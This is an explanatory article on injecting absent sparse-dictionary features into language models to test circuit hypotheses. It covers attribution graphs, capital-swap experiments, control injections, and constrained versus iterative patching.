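# Injecting absent features into a language model to test circuit hypotheses

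## What it means to inject an absent feature

Feature injection is an experimental technique in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A researcher picks an internal signal that corresponds to a concept and stayed off on a given prompt, switches it on while the language model runs, and records how the output changes. Researchers usually do this to test a circuit, which is a proposed account of which internal signals act on which others to produce a response. For example, if signals for California lead to the answer "Sacramento" in the proposed circuit, then switching them on in a prompt about Texas should change the answer to "Sacramento".

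The current technique comes largely from two papers that Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and tries it mostly on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for running the same experiments on models whose weights anyone can download. Other researchers have since applied the method to Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026) and to a version of Gemma 3 that takes images as well as text (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

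### Layers, neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, which keep a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, at every token position. Each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

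where h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention output has joined it. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the last word of a question can draw on a name near its beginning. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and passes the vector through a large bank of neurons. Since every layer only adds, the stream at any depth is a running sum of what earlier layers wrote, and a researcher can slip in a further term. Injection depends on this.

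Individual neurons make poor units of explanation because most are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that often match a concept a person can name. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature's activation must predict the presence of the concept and also affect the model's behaviour. Only an intervention can check the effect on behaviour.

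To find features, researchers train a sparse dictionary, a small auxiliary network whose encoder gives each feature an activation and whose decoder turns those activations back into a vector. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *circuit-tracer*, the paper that describes the public library, that a dictionary often has 32 times as many features as its input has dimensions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once, hence "sparse". A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. A transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and predicts that layer's output, so its features can stand in for the layer's neurons.

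Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is the sum of W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^(ℓ′) over all layers ℓ′ ≤ ℓ. Here a^(ℓ′) is the vector of feature activations at layer ℓ′, and the decoder matrix W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) maps those activations to their contribution at layer ℓ.

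### What an activation of zero means

The activations themselves follow a short rule:

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

Here x is the residual stream at the feature's layer, and each row of the encoder matrix W_enc is the pattern one feature responds to. Multiplying W_enc by x gives each feature a preactivation, a number that measures how strongly the residual stream matches that feature's pattern. JumpReLU turns this into the feature's activation by keeping the number if it is above a threshold and setting it to zero otherwise. A feature is absent, or inactive, if its activation is zero on the prompt under study.

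Nearly all features are absent at any given token. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers. On average, 235 of them are active at a token, or about one in 128,000. The corresponding figures for the 18-layer model are 10 million and 88.

The threshold discards information that is important for injection experiments. For example, two features might each have a threshold of 1. The first is unrelated to the prompt and has a preactivation of −6. The second receives +4 from the context and −3.5 from another active feature, the suppressor, so its preactivation is 0.5. Both features have an activation of zero, but removing the suppressor would raise the second to 4 and leave the first unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a suppressed feature like the second can be central to a response, even though the method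 shows only active features by default. Their example is a group of "can't answer" features that familiar names switch off.

A concept may also be present in the model when its feature in a particular dictionary has zero activation. The large Haiku dictionary has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, so no feature accounts for a fair part of what the MLP layers write. Dictionaries also divide concepts very finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Any single "say 'during'" feature is therefore inactive on at least one prompt where the model goes on to say "during".

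### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A researcher can use a trained transcoder to build a replacement model, which is the original network with the transcoder's reconstructions in place of its MLP outputs. When run on its own, the best replacement for the 18-layer model gives the same top prediction as the original on about half of the test prompts. Barez and colleagues treat this as a limitation and warn that results from such a small model may not carry over to larger ones. But the test was hard because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

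To study a single prompt, they copy the attention patterns and the normalisation factors (the numbers by which the model rescales the stream before each layer) from the original run, and add an error term at each layer for whatever the transcoder missed. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original activations and outputs exactly on that prompt. These corrections guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the two networks reach the output by the same steps.

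The gain is that, with those quantities frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear. An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects for one prompt and one output. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the value

A_(s→t) = a_s × w_(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w_(s→t) is the weight between the two, summed over every linear route from what s writes to what t reads. Adding up all the edges that arrive at t gives its preactivation. The graph leaves out why attention went where it did, because the attention patterns are fixed inputs to the calculation.

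An absent feature therefore has no outgoing edge. Its activation a_s is zero, so the product is zero however large the weight is, but the weight itself doesn't change. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes this as splitting a transcoder feature's activation into a part that depends on the input and a part that depends only on the transcoder's weights, which a researcher can study without any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that the weights alone are a poor guide to what an absent feature would do if it were on, because millions of features share one residual stream and large weights can connect features that never fire together on real text. This is a reason to switch the feature on and observe the effect.

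An absent feature can still have incoming edges. A researcher who suspects that a particular absent feature is relevant can add it to the graph as a target and see which active features push it toward activating and which suppress it. But the researcher has to know which feature to suspect, out of about 30 million candidates.

Even the active features are too numerous to read one by one. Ameisen and colleagues prune each graph, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes often remain. They then group features with similar roles into supernodes, which they treat as single units. For example, on a prompt that asks for the acronym of an invented organisation, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The acronym depends only on the word's first letter, so the three go into one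 supernode. Researchers do this grouping by hand, relying partly on judgement. Lindsey and colleagues guard against hindsight by settling labels and groups before they measure the effect of any intervention.

In the introductory example, Claude 3.5 Haiku is given an unfinished sentence that calls for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly supplies "Austin". In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and the "Texas" and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin". This graph describes the local replacement model. Interventions in the original model test whether the same mechanism operates in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

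### Clamping, inhibition, injection and swap

Clamping means fixing a feature's activation at a chosen value, whatever the model computes for it. In the library that Hanna and colleagues describe, a clamping instruction specifies the layer, the token position, the feature's index and the new value. Their sample instruction sets feature 3829 of layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3 of a prompt about Michael Jordan. This overrides the activation rule for that feature, and the feature's decoder writes the same output as it would if the model had computed the value itself.

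Inhibition clamps an active feature to zero or to a negative multiple of its value. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states.

Injecting an absent feature means giving it a positive activation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked to continue a poem that opens "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it writes a second line that ends in "night". Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature in a different poem that represents "green" as a planned rhyme word. When they injected that feature, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The poem that supplied the feature is called the source prompt, and the poem that received it is the target prompt. The injection strength is the value given to the feature, which researchers usually state as a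 multiple of the feature's activation on the source prompt.

In a swap, the researcher inhibits one group of active features and injects a rival group. Lindsey and colleagues took "California" features from a prompt that mentions Oakland in place of Dallas. On the original prompt, they inhibited "Texas" and activated "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. Before the swap, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 0.44, and "Sacramento" was not among its five most likely answers. Afterwards, "Sacramento" had a probability of 0.30 and "Austin" 0.09. The inhibition alone might explain the fall of "Austin", but the rise of "Sacramento" in particular, rather than some other capital, is evidence that the injected features had an effect.

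In all of these experiments, the researcher must also decide how far an effect may spread inside the network before measuring it. Lindsey and colleagues use constrained patching, which holds the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer.

### Three questions an injection may be meant to answer

The simplest question is what a feature does when it is on. Researchers label features mostly by reading text that activates them, which is evidence about what triggers a feature rather than about its effect. The labels can be wrong even in arithmetic, where they are easy to check. Ameisen and colleagues report that they first thought one feature was for sums that end in 5, when it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. An intervention tests the effect directly. Lindsey and colleagues studied a citation whose year Claude 3.5 Haiku works out by this kind of addition.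 When they replaced the "6 plus 9" features with a "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the corrected label implies.

Researchers may also inject a feature to test whether a proposed pathway exists. If the claim is that "California" features act through "say Sacramento" features, they have to measure those intermediate features as well as the final output, because the model could reach the right answer by another route. With attention frozen, the injected feature's direct effect on the next feature follows almost automatically from the fixed weights, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, so the effects further along the pathway provide most of the test.

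Another question is whether the feature's absence explains the original output, which the model produced without any injection. To show that a component is necessary for a behaviour, Barez and colleagues prescribe removing it and measuring how much of the behaviour is lost. This standard check is unavailable for an absent feature, because the feature is already at zero and removing it changes nothing. The researcher can only add the feature and observe that the output would have been different with it.

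Changing the output by injecting a feature is only weak evidence that the feature's absence explains the original output. Injecting "green" changed the end of the couplet about the moon, but it would be odd to say that the line ended in "night" because "green" was off. By that reasoning, every feature able to alter the line would explain it, and there may be thousands. To explain an output by a feature's absence, a researcher also needs reason to think the feature could plausibly have been active on that prompt, an account of what kept it below threshold, and some evidence that it would otherwise have become active enough on its own to change the answer. The "can't answer" features are promising candidates because they have a known suppressor. Whether an absence explains the output is the hardest of the three questions, and a researcher can't pose it properly without knowing what the feature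 does and by what route. The choice of which features to inject, how strongly and at which position also affects how well it can be answered.

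## Stating the prediction and choosing which features to inject

Before injecting a feature, a researcher has to state what should happen if the proposed circuit is right. Predicting only that the answer will change is too weak, because almost any large disturbance changes a model's answer. A useful prediction includes which downstream features should become more or less active, which should stay the same, and which token the model should produce.

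### From a circuit to a prediction

In the circuit proposed for the Dallas prompt, "Texas" features and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin". Suppose a researcher inhibits "Texas" and injects "California". The circuit then implies the following:

| Part of the circuit | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "say Sacramento" | rises | "California" and "say a capital" should activate it together |
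| "say Austin" | falls | it loses its input from "Texas" |
| "say a capital" | stays about the same | its input comes from "capital", not from the state |
| output | "Sacramento" | "say Sacramento" promotes that word |

The prediction can fail in several ways. The model might still answer "Austin" if it has memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, and Lindsey and colleagues found such a shortcut alongside the two-step route. An answer of "California" would suggest that the injected features only promote the state's name. If the activity of the "say a capital" features dropped sharply, the injection would have disturbed more than the identity of the state, and even the predicted answer would be hard to interpret.

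Predictions that some features will not change help rule out a general disturbance. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "capital" features, "say a capital" and "say Austin" weakened while "Texas" hardly changed. Inhibiting "Dallas" had the reverse effect. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar separation on a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport. Ablating (switching off) either the "Michael Jordan" features or the "sport" features had a large effect on the score for "basketball" and a smaller effect on the other group of features.

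Features in layers before the injection cannot respond to it, and the first features it reaches respond almost automatically, so observing either doesn't test the hypothesis. The predictions worth checking are about features further along the pathway.

Arithmetic makes a failed prediction easy to see. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the problem 36 + 59 and inhibited the features for a number ending in 6. The model output 98 with high confidence, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. If that explanation were right, inhibiting the features for a number ending in 9 should produce 92, since 6 + 6 = 12. The model output 91. The overall pattern of the experiment still supported separate pathways for the last digit and the rough size of the sum, but the 91 contradicted the explanation of the 98.

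### Finding candidates by contrasting two prompts

To find the relevant features among the millions that are absent, researchers run a second prompt where the missing concept does occur and look for features active on one prompt but not the other. Ameisen and colleagues expect such pairs to be central to many circuit analyses. They found the suppressed "can't answer" features by comparing questions about known and unknown people. For the capital circuit, Lindsey and colleagues changed only "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt.

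When two prompts differ by a single word, the researcher can set aside the features they share. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, counted the features for this pair in Gemma-2 2B. The Dallas and Oakland graphs shared 119 features that played the same role in both, and these carried about half of the total influence on the output. Only the Dallas graph had a further 55 features, and only the Oakland graph had a further 62, so comparing the graphs narrows the search from about 2.5 million features to a few dozen.

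Another 29 features appeared in both graphs under different labels. Fifteen of them were labeled "say Austin" in one graph and "say Sacramento" in the other. All 29 are active on both prompts, so they are not absent features, and their labels are evidently too narrow. The two graphs also overlap more than the graphs for most pairs of states, so the contrast is usually less clean than it is here.

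Matched wording should also make the prediction more reliable. The Dallas graph contains no edges from absent features such as "California", so the researcher has to take the prediction from the Oakland graph. The effect of one feature on another at a later word depends on where the model's attention goes. When the prompts differ by one word, attention is probably similar, so the Oakland edges are a reasonable guide. Edges from a less similar prompt, such as a paragraph about Californian history, would be a worse guide.

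Even a well-matched pair may leave too many candidate features. In an experiment on antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues wanted to replace "small" with "hot" and found many features that seemed to fire simply on one of those words. They picked the ones that most influenced the answer in the attribution graph. After they swapped these features, the model gave antonyms of "hot" in English, French and Chinese, even though the features came from an English prompt.

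However, a ranking can leave out useful features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that using only the features with the strongest statistical association with a behaviour is suboptimal for steering (pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept). It suggests adding related features when the dictionary has split one concept across several. This is a reason to inject a whole supernode instead of only its top member.

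To use paired prompts, the researcher must already suspect which concept is missing. Ameisen and colleagues suggest an alternative that they had not tried, which is to ablate the active features and list every absent feature that is only "one ablation away" from being active. In the earlier example of two absent features, this search would find the one whose preactivation a suppressor holds at 0.5, but not the one at −6. With 235 active features per token, removing one feature per run would take about 2,350 runs for a ten-token prompt, which is feasible.

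The search would miss a feature if two suppressors were each enough to keep it off, because removing either one alone would change nothing. This may be common, since dictionaries often split a concept over several features. The search might well also miss "California", which paired prompts do find, because nothing in the Dallas sentence obviously pushes that feature towards activating. It is better suited to finding features that the model came close to using, which are the ones whose absence could explain an answer.

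### The capital swap

The attribution graph for the Oakland prompt has the same shape as the Dallas graph, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features on the Dallas prompt, the model output "Sacramento", as the circuit hypothesis predicts.

This is a good test because Lindsey and colleagues injected features for the state and not for its capital, so the model still had to get from California to Sacramento, as the two-step account requires. They also swapped in other places, and the ones that were not US states needed stronger injections to change the answer. They suggest that features for these places fit less naturally into the mechanisms already active on a prompt about a US state. That is plausible, but a stronger injection also disturbs the model more, so these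 cases are weaker evidence for the circuit than the California case.

A few swaps on one prompt cannot show how often the method works. Birardi and Paulo tried all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states in Gemma-2 2B, inhibiting one state's features and amplifying another's. They let attention respond freely, so the results were not built into the procedure. An automatic method sorted the features into groups for the city, the state and the capital, and the researchers tested each combination of groups. They did the same with questions asking who wrote a book that features a given character. They counted a swap as successful if the new answer appeared in the model's output.

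| Groups swapped | State capitals (2,450 swaps) | Book authors (90 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| input only (city or character) | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| intermediate only (state or book) | 24.1% | 63.3% |
| answer only (capital or author) | 19.8% | 10.0% |
| intermediate and answer | 43.6% | 66.7% |
| all three | 31.5% | 5.6% |

The intermediate row matters most for the two-step hypothesis. Swapping only the book's features produced the right author in 63.3 per cent of cases, which is good evidence that the model gets from character to author by way of the book. The figure for states is much lower, but the hypothesised circuit, the feature labels or the injection strength could be at fault. Swapping the intermediate and answer features together gave the highest rate for both kinds of question, but this is weaker evidence about the circuit because answer features can promote the answer without any intermediate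 step.

Input features, which represent what the model has read, had little effect when injected alone, and adding them to an effective set weakened its effect. The model has mostly finished processing the city name by the time it uses the state, and input features may interfere with the features that shape the answer.

### When a label misleads

A label based on the text that activates a feature may not describe what the feature does when injected. For example, Birardi and Paulo tried to replace Vermont with Kansas, and the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the capital. The "Kansas" features apparently stood for Kansan cities in general. In another swap, they injected features for the company behind Oculus into a question about who founded the company that makes Windows. The model's top answer became "Rift", a product, and the founder's name did not become more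 likely.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured this gap between what activates a feature and what it does. They distinguish input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. For each feature they project its decoder vector onto the model's vocabulary and list the 20 tokens it matches best. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and calculate

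S_out = P_after − P_before, with P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

where r is the rank of the best-placed token on the list among the model's predictions, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. A high score means that the feature pushes the model to say the words on its list.

They scored 100 randomly chosen features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the network, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both. A layer-8 feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. At moderate strength it had no visible effect on the topic, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if "primary" were the preceding word. A layer-22 feature for "hair", with an output score of 0.81, produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair at a well-chosen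 strength and "hair hair hair" when the strength was too high.

Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores improved steering by a factor of two to three, but their baseline was another team's published results on the same benchmark. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the best filter raised the benchmark score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another, so filtering alone accounts for less than the reported gain.

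Features that are good for steering may not be good for testing a circuit. A feature with a high output score produces its word even on a neutral prompt, so researchers learn almost nothing about the circuit if it also produces that word on the target prompt. Features in the middle layers, where intermediate steps such as "California" are likely to be, scored low on both measures. Filtering by output score could therefore remove the features that a circuit test needs. Injecting each candidate into a neutral prompt first is more useful. If "Sacramento" appears only where the model is already retrieving a capital, the injected features are probably working through the circuit.

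A feature's label can also hold at one steering strength and fail at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, point out that researchers usually check a label by steering one feature at one typical strength. They instead tested a range of strengths under each of three conditions: a single feature, several features together, and random directions of matching size. They did most of the work on Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it.

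One Qwen feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it fires on text in which a model denies having thoughts or emotions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked eight questions about the model's identity, such as whether it is sentient, 12 times each at each steering strength. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of the answers contained a disclaimer. If the label described the feature's effect, amplifying the feature should have kept that figure high. At a strength of +500, about a third of the average norm of the residual stream, the figure fell to 34.4 per cent, and the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. At +1000, no answers contained a disclaimer.

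This result is weaker than it looks, because only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of repeated phrases and had a normal range of vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The corresponding feature in Gemma gave cleaner evidence. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered it to −200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent, the share in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6 to 100 per cent, and 88.9 per cent of the answers were intact. A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no further coherent switch, but Qwen's text had often broken down at the strengths where one might have appeared. The study shows that labels can miss a feature's effect but does not estimate how often this happens. The features were probably active before steering, so the experiments amplified or suppressed them rather than injecting them from zero.

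### How well attribution graphs predict the effects

Even with accurate labels, a prediction may be wrong if the graph is inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues tested the accuracy of graphs for 20 prompts by ablating every feature in each graph and recording how much the downstream features changed. They then compared these changes with the influence between each pair of features in the graph, counting both direct and indirect paths. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree and has a maximum of 1, was 0.72, so features with more influence in the graph generally had larger effects.

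The figure has limited bearing on injection, because Ameisen and colleagues obtained it by removing active features, not by adding absent ones. They also ignored the sign of each effect, so the correlation doesn't show whether the graph correctly separates excitation from inhibition. Finally, they divided each change by the downstream feature's original activation, which is impossible for a feature that starts at zero, as "say Sacramento" presumably does in the capital swap.

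They also perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. An appendix puts the similarity at 60 to 80 per cent for the 18-layer model with its largest dictionary. Agreement became much worse over further layers, and the 
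changes differed even more in size than in direction.

A careful prediction should therefore say whether a feature will rise or fall, not by how much, and it is safest for features within a few layers of the injection. The model's answer is farthest from the injection, where the graph is least reliable. Lindsey and colleagues still consider it the most important check, because it is easy to interpret and does not depend on how the patching is done. A specific answer is also unlikely to occur by chance. If the graph were badly wrong about the later layers, injecting "California" would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento" out of all the words in the vocabulary.

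### Control injections

We can measure how unlikely such a success is by injecting other features. For each swap, Birardi and Paulo drew random features from outside every group related to the concepts, matching the real set in number and distribution over layers. With all three groups at the default strength, the labelled features redirected the model to the intended capital in 31.4 per cent of swaps and the random ones in 4.6 per cent. With the best of three random draws and a search over strengths, they report 0.7 per cent for the random features. The lower rate is odd given the extra attempts, but both figures are far below the one for labelled features.

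The random features removed the original answer nearly as often as the labelled features in the state swaps, in 83.4 per cent of cases against 92.8 per cent. On the questions about books, they removed it more often. The disappearance of "Austin" is therefore almost no evidence for a circuit.

Another control tests whether the labels add anything to the graph's own ranking of features by influence. Birardi and Paulo took the most influential features until their total influence matched that of the labelled set, and these succeeded in 4.2 per cent of state swaps. Labelled features succeeded in 72.8 per cent, but that figure counts the best combination of groups for each pair of states, and the influence-ranked features had no groups to choose from. Such a choice made a large difference in a smaller experiment that always injected the features for Dallas, Texas and Austin. There, an early version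 of the control used the labels to choose subsets of the influence-ranked sets, which then succeeded for 63 to 82 per cent of the 49 other states, depending on the size of the set. Without the labels, the same sets succeeded for 2 to 12 per cent.

The same experiment also tested the labels directly. A set of 22 features chosen and grouped by hand succeeded for 38 of the 49 states, but for none when Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels on the same features.

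Random features may be too easy a comparison, since many have no coherent role on the prompt, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also used unrelated but meaningful features of equal strength. Suppressing three particular Qwen features together replaced the content of recipes and repair instructions with meaningless placeholders, but kept the layout, in 7 of 72 answers. Random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount did this in 6 of 2,400. They then suppressed five other groups of three features that were active on ordinary prompts and matched the original group in combined size, and found no placeholders in 360 answers.

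With the unrelated groups, however, between 8.3 and 54.2 per cent of answers were degenerate by a standard test for repetition and very short output, compared with 4.2 per cent with the original three. Counting damage in general would have made the control look more powerful than the real intervention, so a control has to be scored on the particular effect the hypothesis predicts. In the capital swap, that would mean injecting features for something unrelated, such as a sport, at the same strength and counting how often the model answers "Sacramento".

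Lindsey and colleagues fix their labels and groups before they intervene, because controls do not remove the advantage of hindsight. Birardi and Paulo's results show how large that advantage can be. The single combination of groups that worked best across all pairs of states succeeded in 43.6 per cent of swaps. Choosing the best combination for each pair after seeing the results raised this to 69.8 per cent, even before any search over strengths. Birardi and Paulo froze their rules for grouping features after pilot work and before the main experiment. They loosened the definition of success after reading answers that a stricter rule had rejected, but they applied the looser rule to the controls as well.

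Fixing the groups still leaves other choices open, such as the range of layers. Ameisen and colleagues typically try the intervention over different ranges and use the one with the largest effect. A control injection should be tried over the same ranges and selected the same way. Otherwise, some of the difference between it and the real injection will come from the extra attempts.

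## Writing the feature into the forward pass

After choosing a feature and stating a prediction, the researcher has to make the model compute as though the feature were on. If the feature is already active, the researcher can simply double its activation. An absent feature has an activation of zero, so multiplying it has no effect, and the researcher must set an absolute value instead.

The capital swap by Hanna and colleagues required both scaling active features and injecting absent ones. They multiplied the "Texas" activations on the Dallas prompt by −4 and set the "California" activations to ten times their original value. That original value must come from the Oakland prompt, because the "California" features are inactive on the Dallas prompt.

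### The injection formula

To inject a feature, the researcher changes the MLP output of each layer ℓ that the feature writes to by

Δy_ℓ = (a_new − a_old) × d_ℓ

where a_old is the activation the model computed, a_new is the activation the researcher wants, and d_ℓ is the feature's decoder vector for that layer. For an absent feature a_old is zero, so the change is just a_new × d_ℓ. For example, suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 on the Dallas prompt and a "California" feature has an activation of 3 on the Oakland prompt. Multiples of −4 and 10 give new activations of −8 and 30. The researcher therefore adds −10 times the "Texas" decoder vector and 30 times the "California" one.

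Adding only the difference to the MLP output preserves the part that the transcoder fails to reconstruct. If a researcher replaced the whole output with the transcoder's version, the model's answer might change because of reconstruction error rather than the feature. With the formula, setting a feature to its current value leaves the MLP output unchanged.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* gives the same formula for a transcoder with one decoder vector per feature. However, all its experiments used a version of Gemma 3 with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so they directly show only how that modified model behaves.

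For a single absent feature at a single layer, adding a_new × d is the same as clamping the feature to a_new. The two operations differ if the feature is already active. For example, if its activation is 2, clamping it to 5 adds three times its decoder vector, while adding five times the vector brings it to the equivalent of 7.

A feature that was absent in the original run can also become active during the injection. Suppose a researcher injects "California" features at layers 10 and 15, and the first raises the second to 4 before the second is injected. Clamping the second feature to 30 then adds only 26 times its decoder vector, while adding 30 times the vector would bring it to the equivalent of 34. Features can also become active as the model generates several words, since "California" features may activate without injection once "Sacramento" is in the text.

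### Counting a feature twice

A cross-layer feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues warn that injecting the feature by adding each vector as the forward pass reaches that layer can count the feature's effect twice. The decoder vectors describe what the MLPs write when the feature is on, but not whether one layer's output caused another's.

Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes 1 unit to layer 2 and 1 unit to layer 3. On natural text, the MLP in layer 3 produces its unit because it reads the unit from layer 2. If a researcher adds 1 unit at layer 2, the MLP in layer 3 still produces its unit. If the researcher then adds 1 unit at layer 3 as well, layer 3 gets 2 units instead of 1.

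| | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active on natural text | 1 | 1 (caused by layer 2) | 2 |
| Adding the decoder vector at each layer | 1 | 1 (caused by layer 2) + 1 (added) | 3 |
| Constrained patching | 1 | 1 (fixed in advance) | 2 |

The excess grows quickly with the number of layers. If each MLP passed on as much as the layer before it had written, a feature that writes to ten layers would contribute 1 unit at the first layer, 2 at the second, 3 at the third and so on, for a total of 55 units instead of 10.

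Chains like this are probably common. Ameisen and colleagues found that the residual stream in their 18-layer model gets much larger from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying information to keep it legible. A cross-layer transcoder can absorb all of that amplification into one feature. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder put all of them in layer 1.

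The problem remains with per-layer transcoders. Each of their features writes to one layer, but a supernode may contain features from several layers, with earlier ones that normally activate later ones. Adding a fixed vector for every member would then count the later features twice.

### Constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues avoid double counting by working out the altered MLP outputs before the second run begins. The procedure, which they call constrained patching, has four steps:

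1. Run the model on the target prompt without any injection, and record the MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers, and add the change Δy_ℓ to the recorded MLP output of each layer in it.
3. Run the model again, holding the MLP outputs in the range at these precomputed values, whatever the MLPs would now produce.
4. After the last layer in the range, let the MLPs respond freely to the altered residual stream.

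In the worked example, the MLP in layer 3 can no longer respond to layer 2. Its output is the recorded value plus 1 unit, so the total is 2.

The method also overwrites the injection's knock-on effects inside the range. If a researcher injects a feature in layer 1 and patches up to layer 5, the injection can change which features are active in layer 3. But the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5 are already fixed, so they can't reflect that change. A "say Sacramento" feature inside the range might appear to switch on while having little or no effect on the layers just after it. To test whether such a feature affects later layers, the researcher has to end the range before it.

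### Choosing the last layer

Ending the range early leaves more of the model free to respond, but it may write only part of the feature. In the worked example, a range that ends at layer 2 still produces 2 units because the MLP in layer 3 supplies the second. If layer 3's unit had some other cause, the same range would produce only 1 unit. At the other extreme, a range that covered the whole model would fix every MLP output, so the experiment would no longer test how the MLPs respond.

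The attribution graph can help in choosing the last layer of the range. On the prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group, the "Analytics" features promote the answer "DAG" mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond, such as "say DA". Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected that, as they moved the last layer later, the effect of inhibiting "Analytics" would level off before layer 13 and then shrink, because the features that should carry the effect can't respond once the range covers them. A researcher injecting "California" could make a similar prediction from the Oakland graph and end the range just before the main "say Sacramento" features.

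Hanna and colleagues patched layers 16 to 21 in their capital swap, because that was late enough for all the features they had changed to take effect. Gemma-2 2B has 26 layers, numbered from 0, so only the last four MLPs could respond freely. The swap to "Sacramento" is still informative, but most of the later processing could not have produced evidence against the hypothesis.

Keeping the range with the largest effect, as Ameisen and colleagues usually do, biases the result upwards. Suppose an irrelevant injection has a 5 per cent chance of producing the predicted answer with any one range, and the researcher tries 17 ranges. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 58 per cent of the time. Neighbouring ranges give similar results, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5 per cent. Picking the maximum also exaggerates the size of real effects.

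Fixing the range in advance avoids this. When Ameisen and colleagues tested the accuracy of their graphs, they always patched from the feature's own layer to two layers later. They call the choice arbitrary, but it means they didn't search for the range that gave the best correlation. For an injection, a researcher could choose the range on some prompts and test it on others, or publish the results for every range. An effect that appears over many neighbouring ranges is more convincing than one that depends on a single layer.

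### Iterative patching

The alternative is iterative patching, which lets knock-on effects develop inside the range. It works as follows:

1. Set the feature to its new activation and write the result into the residual stream.
2. At the next layer, use the transcoder's encoder to recompute the features from the altered stream, so that some may switch on and others off.
3. Decode these new activations, and repeat for each layer until the end of the range.
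4. Put the resulting residual stream back into the original model and let it compute the rest.

With this method, an injected "California" feature can activate "say Sacramento" within the range, and "say Sacramento" can then influence later features. But each round of encoding and decoding introduces some error, and the next round starts from the distorted result. Ameisen and colleagues report that these errors often cascade.

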